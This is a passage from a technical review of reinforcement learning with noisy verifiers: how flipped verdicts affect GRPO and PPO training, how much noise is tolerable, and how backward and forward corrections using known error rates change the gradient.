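The same noise did far more damage to Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed when the verdicts on 30% of questions were flipped. Gupta and Joshi point out that noise at this level (J = 0.4) should only have slowed its learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning, since it also did worse than Qwen with clean verdicts.

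### Four ways to flip one verdict in ten

The same error rate can do different amounts of harm depending on which verdicts flip together. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* compares four ways of grouping the flips on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three unit tests each, using 374 problems for training and 90 for validation. The policy writes 16 programs per problem, and each program's reward is the share of tests it passes, so the verifier's output for one problem is a table of 16 rows and three columns. The noise can flip the whole table, a column (one test, for all 16 programs), a row (all tests, for one program) or a single cell. Training uses GRPO with clipping and no KL penalty.

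Two models finished with the following validation rewards when each of these units was flipped 10% of the time. The number of seeds is in brackets.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| Whole table | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| Column | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| Row | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| Single cell | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

Flips shared by the whole group reduce performance little or not at all, while flips that single out individual programs reduce it by two to five points. With so few seeds, the sizes of the differences are uncertain, but the pattern has a good mathematical explanation.

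Take a group of two correct and two wrong responses, with advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Flipping all the verdicts replaces each reward r with 1 − r. The group mean m becomes 1 − m, the standard deviation stays the same, and every advantage changes sign. If **A** is the list of clean advantages and the flip happens with probability p, the average is

(1 − p)**A** + p(−**A**) = (1 − 2p)**A**

Both error rates equal p here, so J = 1 − 2p. Flipping 10% of groups leaves 80% of the average signal, and the signal still points in the right direction for any p below one half. Each flipped group contributes the exact reverse of the correct signal, so the unflipped groups cancel it.

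Independent flips give the same average verdicts, but they also reorder the responses within a group. This usually raises the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, so the average gradient is multiplied by Jσ*/σ, the factor from the previous section, instead of by J. If we treat each program as either right or wrong, flipping 10% of verdicts gives a factor of 0.8 when the policy is right half the time, but only 0.62 when it is right 90% of the time.

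Independent flips can also create reward differences between responses that should get the same reward. If all 16 responses are correct, flipping the whole group keeps their rewards equal, so every advantage stays at zero. Independent flips at a 10% rate would change at least one of the 16 rewards in 81% of such groups. When exactly one reward flips, GRPO gives that correct response an advantage of −3.9, and training pushes the policy away from it. This happens more often as the policy improves.

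The factor 1 − 2p applies to the unclipped gradient. Once clipping takes effect, the contributions from flipped and unflipped groups no longer cancel exactly. The remainder pulls the policy back towards the version that generated the responses.

### How much whole-group noise is tolerable?

The same study raised the share of flipped groups to 50% in 37 runs of Qwen3 8B. It averaged the rewards from two fixed evaluations late in training to avoid picking each run's luckiest checkpoint.

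| Groups flipped | Seeds | Validation reward | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

Gupta and Joshi summarize the study as showing that the best reward stays within two points of the clean run with flips of up to 15%, but the study's latest version does not name a noise level that is safe in general. The estimated loss is under one point for noise up to 20%, but the data are also compatible with a loss of nearly three points, and the intervals reflect only variation between seeds on the same 90 problems.

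With 40% noise, the share of problems solved on the first attempt peaked at 75.6%, compared with 81.4% for clean training, but the share solved at least once in 16 attempts was 89.4% in both cases. Noise at this level seems to have made the policy less consistent without reducing the range of problems it could solve.

Some of what the noisy runs learned was unrelated to correctness. A response without a code block received a reward of −0.25, which the noise never altered. The policy could therefore learn to produce code even when half the groups were flipped, and its reward rose from 0.487 before training to an average peak of 0.599. Early responses were often cut off before they finished, so part of the clean run's gain may also come from learning to give an answer at all. Like the phrase rewards in mathematics, these effects make training look more tolerant of noise than learning from the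 verdicts is.

The study also tried 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates, with one seed each. This experiment can't show which kind of error is worse, because it applies each kind to a whole group at once. One random draw decides whether all the passes in a group become fails, and another decides whether all the fails become passes. If both happen, every advantage changes sign. If only one happens, all the rewards are equal and the advantages are zero. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the training signal statistically the same, apart from a negligible effect of the format penalty. Yet the peak rewards of swapped pairs differ by up to 2.6 points (0.860 and 0.886 when the rates are 0.5 and 0.15), so differences of that size between single runs in the other experiments could also be chance.

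In a check on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, peak accuracy was 60.0% with clean rewards, 60.4% with 5% of groups flipped and 60.3% with 30% flipped. Each figure comes from a single run with a related algorithm, GSPO. The model scored 54.0% before training, so clean rewards raised accuracy by only 6 points, leaving little gain that noise could reduce.

Real judges can be worse than heavy random noise. When Qwen3 4B judged the programs in place of the unit tests, the policy's true reward peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Flipping 40% of groups at random gave an average peak of 0.817. The judge accepted more than 90% of correct programs, so false negatives were not its main problem. With a larger judge, Qwen3 30B-A3B, the policy reached 0.871. Each judge had only one run, and we can't tell from the experiment which of the judges'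 errors mattered.

### Can more responses make up for noise?

If noise only slows learning, more compute should compensate for it. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, an ICML workshop paper, using GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO with clipping and a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). They flipped verdicts independently and tried every combination of ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, each with 8, 16 and 32 responses per prompt. Each of the 108 runs per model used one seed and one pass over the data.

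More responses helped, but at the same number of responses the noisiest runs stayed well behind the cleaner ones. Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that compute can't replace a better verifier. They summarize the results for the larger model with a fitted formula, in which G is the number of responses per prompt:

accuracy ≈ 0.508 + 0.565ρ⁺ + 0.577ρ⁻ − 0.936(ρ⁺)² − 1.052(ρ⁻)² − 1.978ρ⁺ρ⁻ + 0.0344 log₂ G

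The formula can't be used to test whether the gap closes. G appears only in the last term, so every doubling adds 3.4 points at every noise level and the gap stays the same by construction. The supplementary runs, which set ρ⁺ equal to ρ⁻ and use between 4 and 64 responses, are more informative. With 30% of verdicts flipped, the larger model did better with 64 responses than with 4 responses and clean verdicts. The same was true of the smaller model even with 40% flipped. Extra compute did make up for noise in these runs, but it took 16 times as many responses to beat the weakest clean run.

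This is also not a direct test of "rate, not fate", which concerns the number of updates. Sampling more responses makes each update less random, but it does not replace further training. Mitsuhashi and colleagues stopped after one pass because the training reward had levelled off in preliminary runs. Their noisier runs took considerably more steps to approach their final accuracy, as the equation predicts. The KL penalty is too weak to explain the levelling off. With β = 0.01 and a reference accuracy of 20%, the KL-shifted optimum is above 0.999 for any J of 0.1 or more. Accuracy is more likely limited by what a small model can learn from these problems, which the theory does not include.

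The abstract also states that false negatives do more harm than false positives and that this harm grows steadily with the false-negative rate. The fitted formula doesn't support the second claim. When ρ⁺ is zero, raising ρ⁻ from 0 to 0.27 increases the predicted accuracy by nearly eight points. This increase is probably an artefact of fitting a quadratic to single runs.

The results for the two models differ on the first claim. When one error rate is 0.5 and the other is zero, the larger model's fitted accuracy is 2.3 points lower with false negatives than with false positives, while the smaller model's is 4.4 points lower with false positives. The mean-field theory could explain this difference, because it predicts that false positives slow a policy more while it is mostly wrong and false negatives slow it more once it is mostly right. With clean verdicts and eight responses, fitted accuracy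 after training is 40% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one. The Python policy, which started at 13%, also lost more to false positives. This evidence is only suggestive because each setting was run with one seed.

### Accuracy gains from random rewards

The theory doesn't predict any improvement at J = 0, yet some models have improved on rewards that carry no information about correctness. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, cite experiments by Shao and colleagues in which training on supposedly all-wrong answer keys raised MATH-500 scores by up to 24%. Shao and colleagues suggest that training draws out reasoning habits the model acquired in pretraining. Zhu and Kang attribute the gains to errors in the answer keys, because 16.4% of the "wrong" answers were right. After they removed those answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B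 did no better than when they rewarded it just for putting an answer in a box, and scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than with clean keys. When they used random integers as the answer key, it finished below its starting accuracy. But training on only wrong answers still raised the model's first-attempt accuracy, so their result doesn't rule out Shao and colleagues' explanation. Clipping may also contribute, since it can make the average update nonzero even at J = 0. Leaked test questions may contribute too, because Qwen2.5-7B can complete some MATH-500 problems word for word from their opening lines.

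### Why the losses differ so much

Training length explains much of the contrast between the two Python experiments, because slower learning matters little when a run is long enough. Qwen2.5-3B was still improving after its two passes over the data, and at J = 0.3 it had made between 23% and 40% of the clean run's gain. Qwen3 8B went through its 374 problems about 33 times. It kept 95% of the clean gain with 30% of groups flipped (J = 0.4) and 79% with 40% flipped (J = 0.2). Each pass also drew new flips, so a problem with reversed verdicts on one pass probably had correct ones on the next. A rule-based checker would repeat the same mistake on all 33 passes.

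All four studies use clipping, and only Mitsuhashi and colleagues add a KL penalty, a very small one, so these settings do little to distinguish the studies. They may help explain the results of El Mansouri and colleagues, who trained with a KL penalty and no clipping and lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points to independent flips. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy run's score by about 6 points.

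The effect of the noise's structure depends on the algorithm. Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of individual responses to have little effect on final accuracy, but the MBPP results under GRPO suggest otherwise. Flipping whole questions also does more harm under PPO than under GRPO, because the critic can't identify the flipped questions. If all four responses to a flipped question are wrong, each receives a reward of 1. GRPO then gives each an advantage of zero, but PPO reinforces all four because the critic predicted a lower reward.

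This should hurt most when the policy is rarely right, and may partly explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under PPO. The same model did not collapse on MBPP, where it was trained with GRPO and the flips applied to whole groups. Its peak reward there was 0.658 with clean verdicts and between 0.643 and 0.678 with noisy ones, with one seed per noise level. The task was also different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

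Pretraining probably accounts for some of the difference between model families. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-Math, whose pretraining included an extra trillion tokens of mathematics, with a general-purpose Llama model. After further pretraining on mathematics, Llama responded to reinforcement learning much as Qwen did.

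## How does knowing both rates repair the gradient?

The backward correction uses a verifier's two error rates to replace each verdict with a number whose average is the true reward. It applies to a single verdict the same arithmetic that recovered the count of 300 correct responses from the count of 310 accepted ones.

The average verdict on a response is ρ⁺ + J r*. Subtracting ρ⁺ and dividing by J leaves r*, so the corrected reward is

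r̂ = (r̃ − ρ⁺) / J

and its average is (ρ⁺ + J r* − ρ⁺)/J = r*. With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, J is 0.7. An accepted response then scores 0.9/0.7 = 1.286, and a rejected one scores −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. Both averages come out right:

| | Accepted (scores 1.286) | Rejected (scores −0.143) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response | 80% of the time | 20% of the time | 1.029 − 0.029 = 1 |
| Wrong response | 10% of the time | 90% of the time | 0.129 − 0.129 = 0 |

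Requiring the averages to be 1 and 0 gives two equations in the two scores, which have exactly one solution unless J = 0. The formula also works when J is negative. At ρ⁺ = 0.6 and ρ⁻ = 0.5, an accepted response scores −4 and a rejected one scores 6, so the correction automatically reverses the misleading verdicts.

If the reward is correct on average, so is the policy gradient, which multiplies each response's ∇ log π by its reward. Class-conditional errors depend only on whether the response is correct, so averaging over them turns r̂ into r* without changing ∇ log π. Cai and colleagues derived the correction for RLVR this way, and El Mansouri and colleagues use the same formula.

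The correction is right only on average. A correct response that the verifier rejects still scores −0.143, the same as a rejected wrong response, and training still makes the policy less likely to produce it.

### The cost in variance

For a correct response, the verdict is 1 with probability 1 − ρ⁻ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is ρ⁻(1 − ρ⁻). The correction divides by J, which divides the variance by J². The corrected variance is therefore ρ⁻(1 − ρ⁻)/J² for a correct response and ρ⁺(1 − ρ⁺)/J² for a wrong one, or 0.33 and 0.18 in the example. With a perfect verifier, both would be zero.

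Both grow quickly as J shrinks. In the next table, the two error rates are equal, so the added variance is the same for correct and wrong responses.

| ρ⁺ = ρ⁻ | J | Score if accepted | Score if rejected | Added variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 5.50 | −4.50 | 24.75 |

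The variance of the true reward across a policy's responses is at most 0.25. At J = 0.1, the noise variance of a single corrected reward is about a hundred times that.

The correction neither adds nor loses information, because each verdict maps to one corrected reward and can be recovered from it. It multiplies both the difference in average reward between correct and wrong responses and the random error by 1/J, so the number of responses needed to tell two policies apart still grows with 1/J².

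### From noisy labels to noisy rewards

The formula comes from research on classifiers trained on mislabelled examples. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) studied two-class problems in which each label flips with a known probability that depends on its class. They replaced the loss, the penalty for a bad prediction, with a combination of the losses for the two possible labels whose average over the random flips equals the loss on the true label. If the "loss" is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, their formula reduces to r̂. Their bound on the trained classifier's error includes a term that grows with 1/J. In experiments, they tuned the rates by cross-validation instead of assuming them, and their methods exceeded 88% accuracy on a synthetic dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted.

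In classification, the correction can change which answer is best. Suppose that 40% of positive examples are labeled negative and that all negative examples are labeled correctly. An example that is truly positive with probability 0.7 then has a positive label with probability only 0.42, so a classifier that fits the noisy labels perfectly will call it negative. The noise has raised the true probability above which the classifier predicts positive from 0.5 to 0.83, and the correction returns it to 0.5. In RLVR, noise with constant rates doesn't change which policy is best when J is positive, because the most accurate policy still has the highest pass rate.

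Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the method to any number of classes and named it. They collect the flip probabilities in a matrix T. Their "backward" correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of T to undo the noise. Their "forward" correction multiplies the network's predictions by T and compares the result with the noisy labels. The forward correction needs no inverse and did better in their experiments. They warn that inverting T can cause numerical problems and suggest mixing T with the identity matrix first, which amounts to assuming less noise than measured.

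They also note that a sufficiently flexible model shouldn't need correcting in principle, because many kinds of label noise leave the best classifier unchanged. They still expect correction to help in practice because training sets are finite. In RLVR, too, it is unclear whether the correction is needed.

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, brought the idea into reinforcement learning. They allow any finite number of reward levels and describe the noise with a confusion matrix C. Multiplying the list of rewards by the inverse of C gives "surrogate rewards" whose averages equal the true rewards. They prove that Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action, still converges to the optimal values with these rewards. For one variant of Q-learning, their upper bound on the number of samples needed grows with 1/det(C)². With two reward levels,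 det(C) is J.

Some of the study's largest gains came on CartPole, a simulation in which an agent moves a cart to balance a pole. The agent earns +1 for every step, up to 200 steps, and the noise turns some of these rewards into −1. At a noise weight of 0.7 on the study's scale, the algorithm DQN averaged 17.2 with the noisy rewards and 185.8 with surrogate rewards based on the known rates.

In CartPole, noise can change the best policy even when J is positive. Every true reward is +1, so if noise flips 70% of them to −1, the average reward per step is −0.4. An agent that maximizes its total reward should then let the pole fall as soon as possible. J is still 0.3, because there are no true rewards of −1 to flip the other way. The constant offset that noise adds to each expected reward matters here because the agent controls how many rewards it collects. In RLVR each response receives exactly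 one verdict, so a constant offset can't favour one response over another.

On five Atari games at a noise weight of 0.3, surrogate rewards with known rates raised the combined score from 5,577 to 12,258. Most of that increase came from two games, Carnival and Phoenix. At a weight of 0.1, one of the five games did slightly worse with the correction. In some CartPole runs, agents trained on surrogate rewards learned faster than agents trained on the true ones. Wang and colleagues conjecture that adding noise and then removing its bias makes the agent explore more. A later extension, *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024), generalizes the confusion matrix to continuous rewards.

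### Why GRPO cancels the correction

Subtracting ρ⁺ from every verdict lowers the group's mean by the same amount, so the shift disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. Dividing every verdict by a positive J also divides the standard deviation by J, so the rescaling disappears when GRPO divides by it. The advantages are exactly what they were before. (If J is negative, they change sign.)

We can see this in the earlier group of four responses, in which the verifier accepted A and rejected B, C and D:

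| | Advantage of A | Advantage of B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO, verdicts | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Dr. GRPO, corrected rewards | +1.07 | −0.36 |
| GRPO, verdicts | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| GRPO, corrected rewards | +1.73 | −0.58 |

El Mansouri and colleagues therefore correct the rewards and also change the divisor. With a perfect verifier, GRPO would divide by σ* = √(p(1 − p)). Nobody observes σ*, but the corrected rewards contain enough information to estimate its square. Their variance is p(1 − p) plus the variance that the noise added, and the added part follows from the two rates and the accuracy. Subtracting it gives the estimate

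Z = Var(r̂) − [r̄ρ⁻(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − r̄)ρ⁺(1 − ρ⁺)] / J²

where r̄ is the group's mean corrected reward and stands in for the unknown accuracy p.

The full algorithm first measures ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ on a calibration set. At each training step, it samples a group of responses, corrects the verdicts and subtracts the group mean. Dr. GRPO uses the result directly, while GRPO divides it by √Z, or by √ε if Z falls below a small positive constant ε. The algorithm then updates the policy as usual, with a KL penalty.

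For Dr. GRPO, the average corrected gradient of the reward term exactly equals the average clean one. The same would be true for GRPO if the algorithm could divide by σ* itself. Instead, it divides by the square root of Z. Z is an unbiased estimate of σ*² and approaches it as the group grows, but dividing by its square root doesn't give an unbiased gradient. El Mansouri and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much an update improves true accuracy. With σ* as the divisor, this bound is the same as without noise.

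Their experiments use groups of five, which is far from the large-group limit. At ρ⁺ = 0.2 and ρ⁻ = 0.1, Z is 0.08 when the verifier accepts one of the five responses, 0.33 when it accepts two, 0.37 when it accepts three and 0.20 when it accepts four. The values for two and three are too high, because the quantity Z estimates cannot exceed 0.25. At the rates measured for Llama3.1-8B-ORM, one of their reward models, Z is −0.15 when four responses are accepted. The divisor is then √ε, so a small ε would make that group's advantages very large.

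### Results with artificial noise

El Mansouri and colleagues first tested the correction on GSM8K, flipping verdicts at known rates. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B with Dr. GRPO for ten passes over the data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| ρ⁺, ρ⁻ | J | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 74.33 | | 65.69 | |
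| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.11 | 71.78 | 60.11 | 70.55 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.40 | 71.17 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.92 | 70.58 | 52.99 | 68.51 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.21 | 68.31 | 50.18 | 54.66 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.38 | 56.34 | 34.98 | 38.53 |

The correction helped in all ten comparisons. For Qwen, it recovered between 21% and 55% of the accuracy lost to noise. It can't be expected to recover all of it, because it restores the average gradient but doesn't remove the random error around that average.

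For Llama, three of the corrected runs beat the run with clean verdicts by 2.8 to 5.4 points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, helping the model generalize. A simpler possibility is that the clean run happened to score low. All three comparisons use that same run, so if its score was a few points low by chance, the correction would look better than perfect verdicts in each of them.

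On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the gains from correction ranged from 0.5 to 6.7 points. Qwen3-4B scored 52.2% with clean verdicts. At J = 0.3, it scored 24.9% without correction and 31.6% with it, so about three quarters of the loss remained. Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing to noise, which left little to recover. Its uncorrected score was higher at J = 0.3 (52.6%) than at J = 0.7 (51.0%). More noise shouldn't help, so a difference of this size may be due to chance.

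A shorter test on Llama-3.2-1B checked whether clipping makes the correction unnecessary. After 50 updates, the corrected runs led the uncorrected ones by 5.6 to 6.7 points without clipping and by 2.2 to 7.7 points with two standard clipping settings. With very tight clipping, they were within about a point of each other. Clipping evidently does not replace the correction, although very tight clipping leaves the correction with little effect.

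### Results with real reward models

In the second set of experiments, reward models supplied the verdicts, and El Mansouri and colleagues measured each model's error rates on a held-out fifth of the data. These verifiers don't flip coins, so the class-conditional assumption holds only approximately at best. The results with Dr. GRPO were:

| Policy and task | Reward model | J | Uncorrected | Corrected | Gain |
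|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 72.61 | 74.88 | 2.27 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.90 | 73.20 | 2.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 63.98 | 68.50 | 4.52 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 52.52 | 59.21 | 6.69 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, APPS | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 9.01 | 10.50 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, APPS | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 8.55 | 8.68 | 0.13 |

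The test portion of APPS used here has 3,765 programming problems, so Llama's gain of 0.13 points is about five extra problems solved. The gains on GSM8K are larger. With Llama3.1-8B-ORM as the verifier, both corrected policies scored higher than the policies trained on perfect verdicts in the first set of experiments, again probably because single runs vary by a few points.

### An accidental measure of run-to-run variation

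An extra arm in the GRPO experiments shows how large this variation is. El Mansouri and colleagues correct the rewards in this arm, then divide by the corrected rewards' standard deviation. They show elsewhere in the paper that this leaves every advantage unchanged. The arm is therefore equivalent to ordinary uncorrected GRPO, and any difference between the two arms' results must come from something other than the method.

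| Source of the verdicts (Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K) | Uncorrected | Corrected rewards, own standard deviation | Corrected rewards, √Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial noise, ρ⁺ = 0.2, ρ⁻ = 0.1 | 75.73 | 75.44 | 77.88 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.47 | 72.82 | 79.12 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.37 | 73.13 | 75.18 |

The two equivalent arms differ by 0.3, 3.7 and 0.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues read the results with reward models as evidence that correcting the rewards without adjusting the variance makes performance worse, but their own algebra rules this out. Unless the code for the two arms differs in some other way, the 3.7-point gap is ordinary variation between training runs. All runs used the same random seed, but tiny rounding differences can change which word a model samples, and the runs then diverge.

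The three pairs suggest that identical runs typically differ by about two points, although three pairs give only a rough estimate. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also trained a model of about a billion parameters on GSM8K with GRPO. Its two seeds with 30% of verdicts flipped scored 48.1% and 50.1%, again two points apart.

The full GRPO correction beat the uncorrected arm by 2.2 to 2.8 points, so no single gain can be distinguished from the variation. But the full correction came first in all three rows. The chance of this would be 1 in 27 if the correction had no effect, so the result is suggestive but not strong evidence.

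The evidence that the correction helps is stronger for Dr. GRPO. Across both kinds of noise, the corrected run did better than the uncorrected run in all 22 full-length comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck alone. How much the correction helps is much less certain, because each figure comes from only one run with it and one without.

### Is the correction just a different learning rate?

Egashira and colleagues describe the correction proposed by Cai and colleagues as "effectively a change in learning rate". The algebra for Dr. GRPO bears them out. Every corrected reward in a group contains the same term, −ρ⁺/J, so subtracting the group mean removes it. That leaves

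corrected advantage = (r̃ − group mean of r̃) / J

For every response in every group, the corrected advantage is the uncorrected advantage divided by J. If the rates are constant, the correction therefore multiplies the whole reward gradient by one number. In the experiments with real reward models, this number was about 1.7 for AceMath-7B-RM, 2.2 for Llama3.1-8B-ORM and 4.2 for RM-Mistral-7B. Under plain gradient descent with no KL penalty, raising the learning rate by the same factor without the correction would produce an identical run. The same is true with clipping, because multiplying every advantage by a positive constant multiplies the clipped objective by that constant.

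The false-positive rate has dropped out except through J, so for Dr. GRPO "knowing both rates" amounts to knowing their sum.

When training includes a KL penalty, the correction changes the balance between reward and penalty, because it enlarges the reward gradient but not the penalty gradient. This is equivalent to multiplying the penalty coefficient β by J and the learning rate by 1/J. The change to β undoes the shift in the optimum that noise causes under a KL penalty, which helps when the penalty is strong.

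El Mansouri and colleagues trained with AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. Multiplying all the gradients by a constant therefore has almost no effect on AdamW's steps, so in their setup the correction doesn't act as a change in learning rate either. Its remaining effect comes mainly from changing the balance with the KL penalty, along with a limit they placed on the size of each gradient.

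This makes their larger gains hard to explain. With their weak KL penalty (β = 0.01), the theoretical optimum is close to perfect accuracy even at J = 0.1, yet Llama-3.2-1B gained 15.5 points at J = 0.5. The KL term may matter more during training than at the optimum, or the limit on gradient size may interact with the correction. Single runs can't show which explanation is right, or whether the gains were due to chance.

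El Mansouri and colleagues didn't compare the correction with an uncorrected baseline whose learning rate and KL penalty β had been retuned. They kept both the same in every run, so their uncorrected runs may simply have had poor settings for noisy rewards. For Dr. GRPO with constant error rates, we can predict the result of this comparison, because some choice of the two settings reproduces the corrected run exactly, apart from the limit on gradient size. The correction supplies those settings without a search. A trainer who doesn't know J would have to find them by trial and error, and we don't know how much accuracy an ordinary search would recover.

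For GRPO, the correction is only partly equivalent to changing the learning rate, because √Z varies from group to group. At ρ⁺ = 0.2 and ρ⁻ = 0.1, with five responses per prompt, the correction raises the weight of a group with one accepted response by 73% relative to a group with three, which no single learning rate can do. On average, the correction moves GRPO's prompt weights back towards those it would give under a perfect verifier, including the extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts. Dr. GRPO was designed to remove that extra weight, so restoring it isn't obviously an improvement.

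### When the rates differ between prompts

When error rates differ between prompts and the trainer knows them, the correction changes the relative weights of the prompts as well as the gradient's overall scale. Uncorrected training weights accuracy on each prompt x by J(x). Dividing each verdict by its prompt's J(x) makes the weights equal again.

In the earlier example, an update gained one point of accuracy on a prompt with J = 0.9 and lost two points on a prompt with J = 0.3, but still increased the total reward computed from the raw verdicts. Dividing by J corrects the measured changes to a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, so the update now lowers the total reward. With a KL penalty, dividing by J(x) is equivalent to giving each prompt its own penalty coefficient of J(x)β, which no single global coefficient can match.

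A single pair of average rates doesn't achieve this, because it multiplies the verdicts on both prompts by the same number and leaves their relative weights at 0.9 and 0.3. El Mansouri and colleagues let the rates vary by prompt in their theory, but they estimate one global pair in every experiment and leave finer estimates, such as separate rates for each difficulty level, to future work. So their experiments don't test the case where the correction would help most.

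Equal weights also make updates noisier, because dividing by a small J(x) magnifies the noise on the prompts where the verifier is least informative. If the two error rates are equal, a prompt with J = 0.1 has about 175 times the added variance of one with J = 0.8, so a few low-J prompts could account for most of the randomness in an update. One compromise, which Patrini and colleagues recommend, is to mix the flip probabilities with the identity matrix. With a weight of 0.2 on the identity, J = 0.1 becomes 0.28, and the multiplier 1/J falls from 10 to 3.6. At J = 0.8, the multiplier only falls from 1.25 to 1.19. Wang and colleagues similarly propose averaging the corrected and uncorrected rewards. Both methods reduce variance but add some bias.

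Zhu and Kang object that corrections of this kind assume independent random errors and accurate error rates, whereas most verifiers in use are deterministic rules. A wrong answer key is the clearest case. It gives a prompt a J of zero or less even when the average J is high, and a global correction then amplifies the misleading verdicts along with the useful ones. A prompt-specific correction could reverse the misleading verdicts when J is negative, but only if someone already knew the key was wrong, and then it would be easier to fix the key.

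## Can the gradient be corrected with the false-negative rate alone?

The forward correction needs only ρ⁻, the rate at which the verifier rejects correct responses. It doesn't need ρ⁺ because it changes only the baseline, and a constant baseline has no effect on the average update. A wrong value of ρ⁻ therefore doesn't change the average update either. If the forward correction helps, it must do so through the variance of the updates or its treatment of small groups.

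Cai and colleagues proposed the forward correction alongside the backward correction. It shares a name with the label-noise method of Patrini and colleagues, but it reweights gradient terms rather than adjusting the model's predictions.

### How the weights work

Each response's ∇ log π gets a weight of ρ⁻ if the verifier accepts the response and ρ⁻ − 1 if it rejects it. With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8:

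| | Accepted (weight 0.2) | Rejected (weight −0.8) | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response | 80% of the time | 20% of the time | 0.16 − 0.16 = 0 |
| Wrong response | 10% of the time | 90% of the time | 0.02 − 0.72 = −0.7 |

Correct responses average zero for any ρ⁻, because (1 − ρ⁻)ρ⁻ + ρ⁻(ρ⁻ − 1) = 0, and wrong responses average −J. In both cases the average equals J(r* − 1), which is J times the true reward r*, minus the constant J. The constant drops out of the average gradient, so the average update is J times the true gradient. The false-positive rate affects the average update's size, through J, but not its direction.

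### Why this amounts to a baseline

Both weights equal the verdict minus the same number:

weight = r̃ − (1 − ρ⁻)

A perfect policy would have a pass rate of 1 − ρ⁻. Uncorrected training with no baseline uses weights of 1 and 0, and its average update is also J times the true gradient. Using a baseline of 0.5, or any other constant, gives the same average update.

Suppose a trainer believes that ρ⁻ is 0.4 when it is really 0.2. The weights become 0.4 and −0.6, so correct responses get an average weight of 0.2 and wrong ones get −0.5. The difference is still 0.7, so the average update doesn't change.

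The forward weight equals J(r̂ − 1), where r̂ is the backward-corrected reward, so the two corrections differ only in baseline and scale. The scale matters in three situations, one of which is when J is negative. The backward correction then reverses the misleading verdicts, while the forward correction still gives accepted responses positive weight and rejected ones negative weight. At ρ⁺ = 0.6 and ρ⁻ = 0.5, these weights are 0.5 and −0.5, so wrong responses get an average weight of +0.1 and correct ones get 0. Someone who knows only ρ⁻ can't detect this problem.

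Under a KL penalty, the backward correction restores the optimum, but the forward correction leaves it shifted towards the reference policy. If J differs between prompts, the forward correction also still weights accuracy on each prompt in proportion to that prompt's J. Fixing either problem requires J, which can't be determined from ρ⁻ alone.

### Eight responses, three accepted

GRPO already has a baseline, the group mean, so what matters in practice is whether 1 − ρ⁻ is a better one. Suppose the verifier accepts three of eight responses and ρ⁻ is 0.2. Before any division by the standard deviation, the weights are:

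| | Accepted | Rejected | Sum over the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean as baseline (0.375) | +0.625 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Forward correction (0.8) | +0.2 | −0.8 | −3.4 |
| Group mean, none accepted | – | 0 | 0 |
| Forward correction, none accepted | – | −0.8 | −6.4 |

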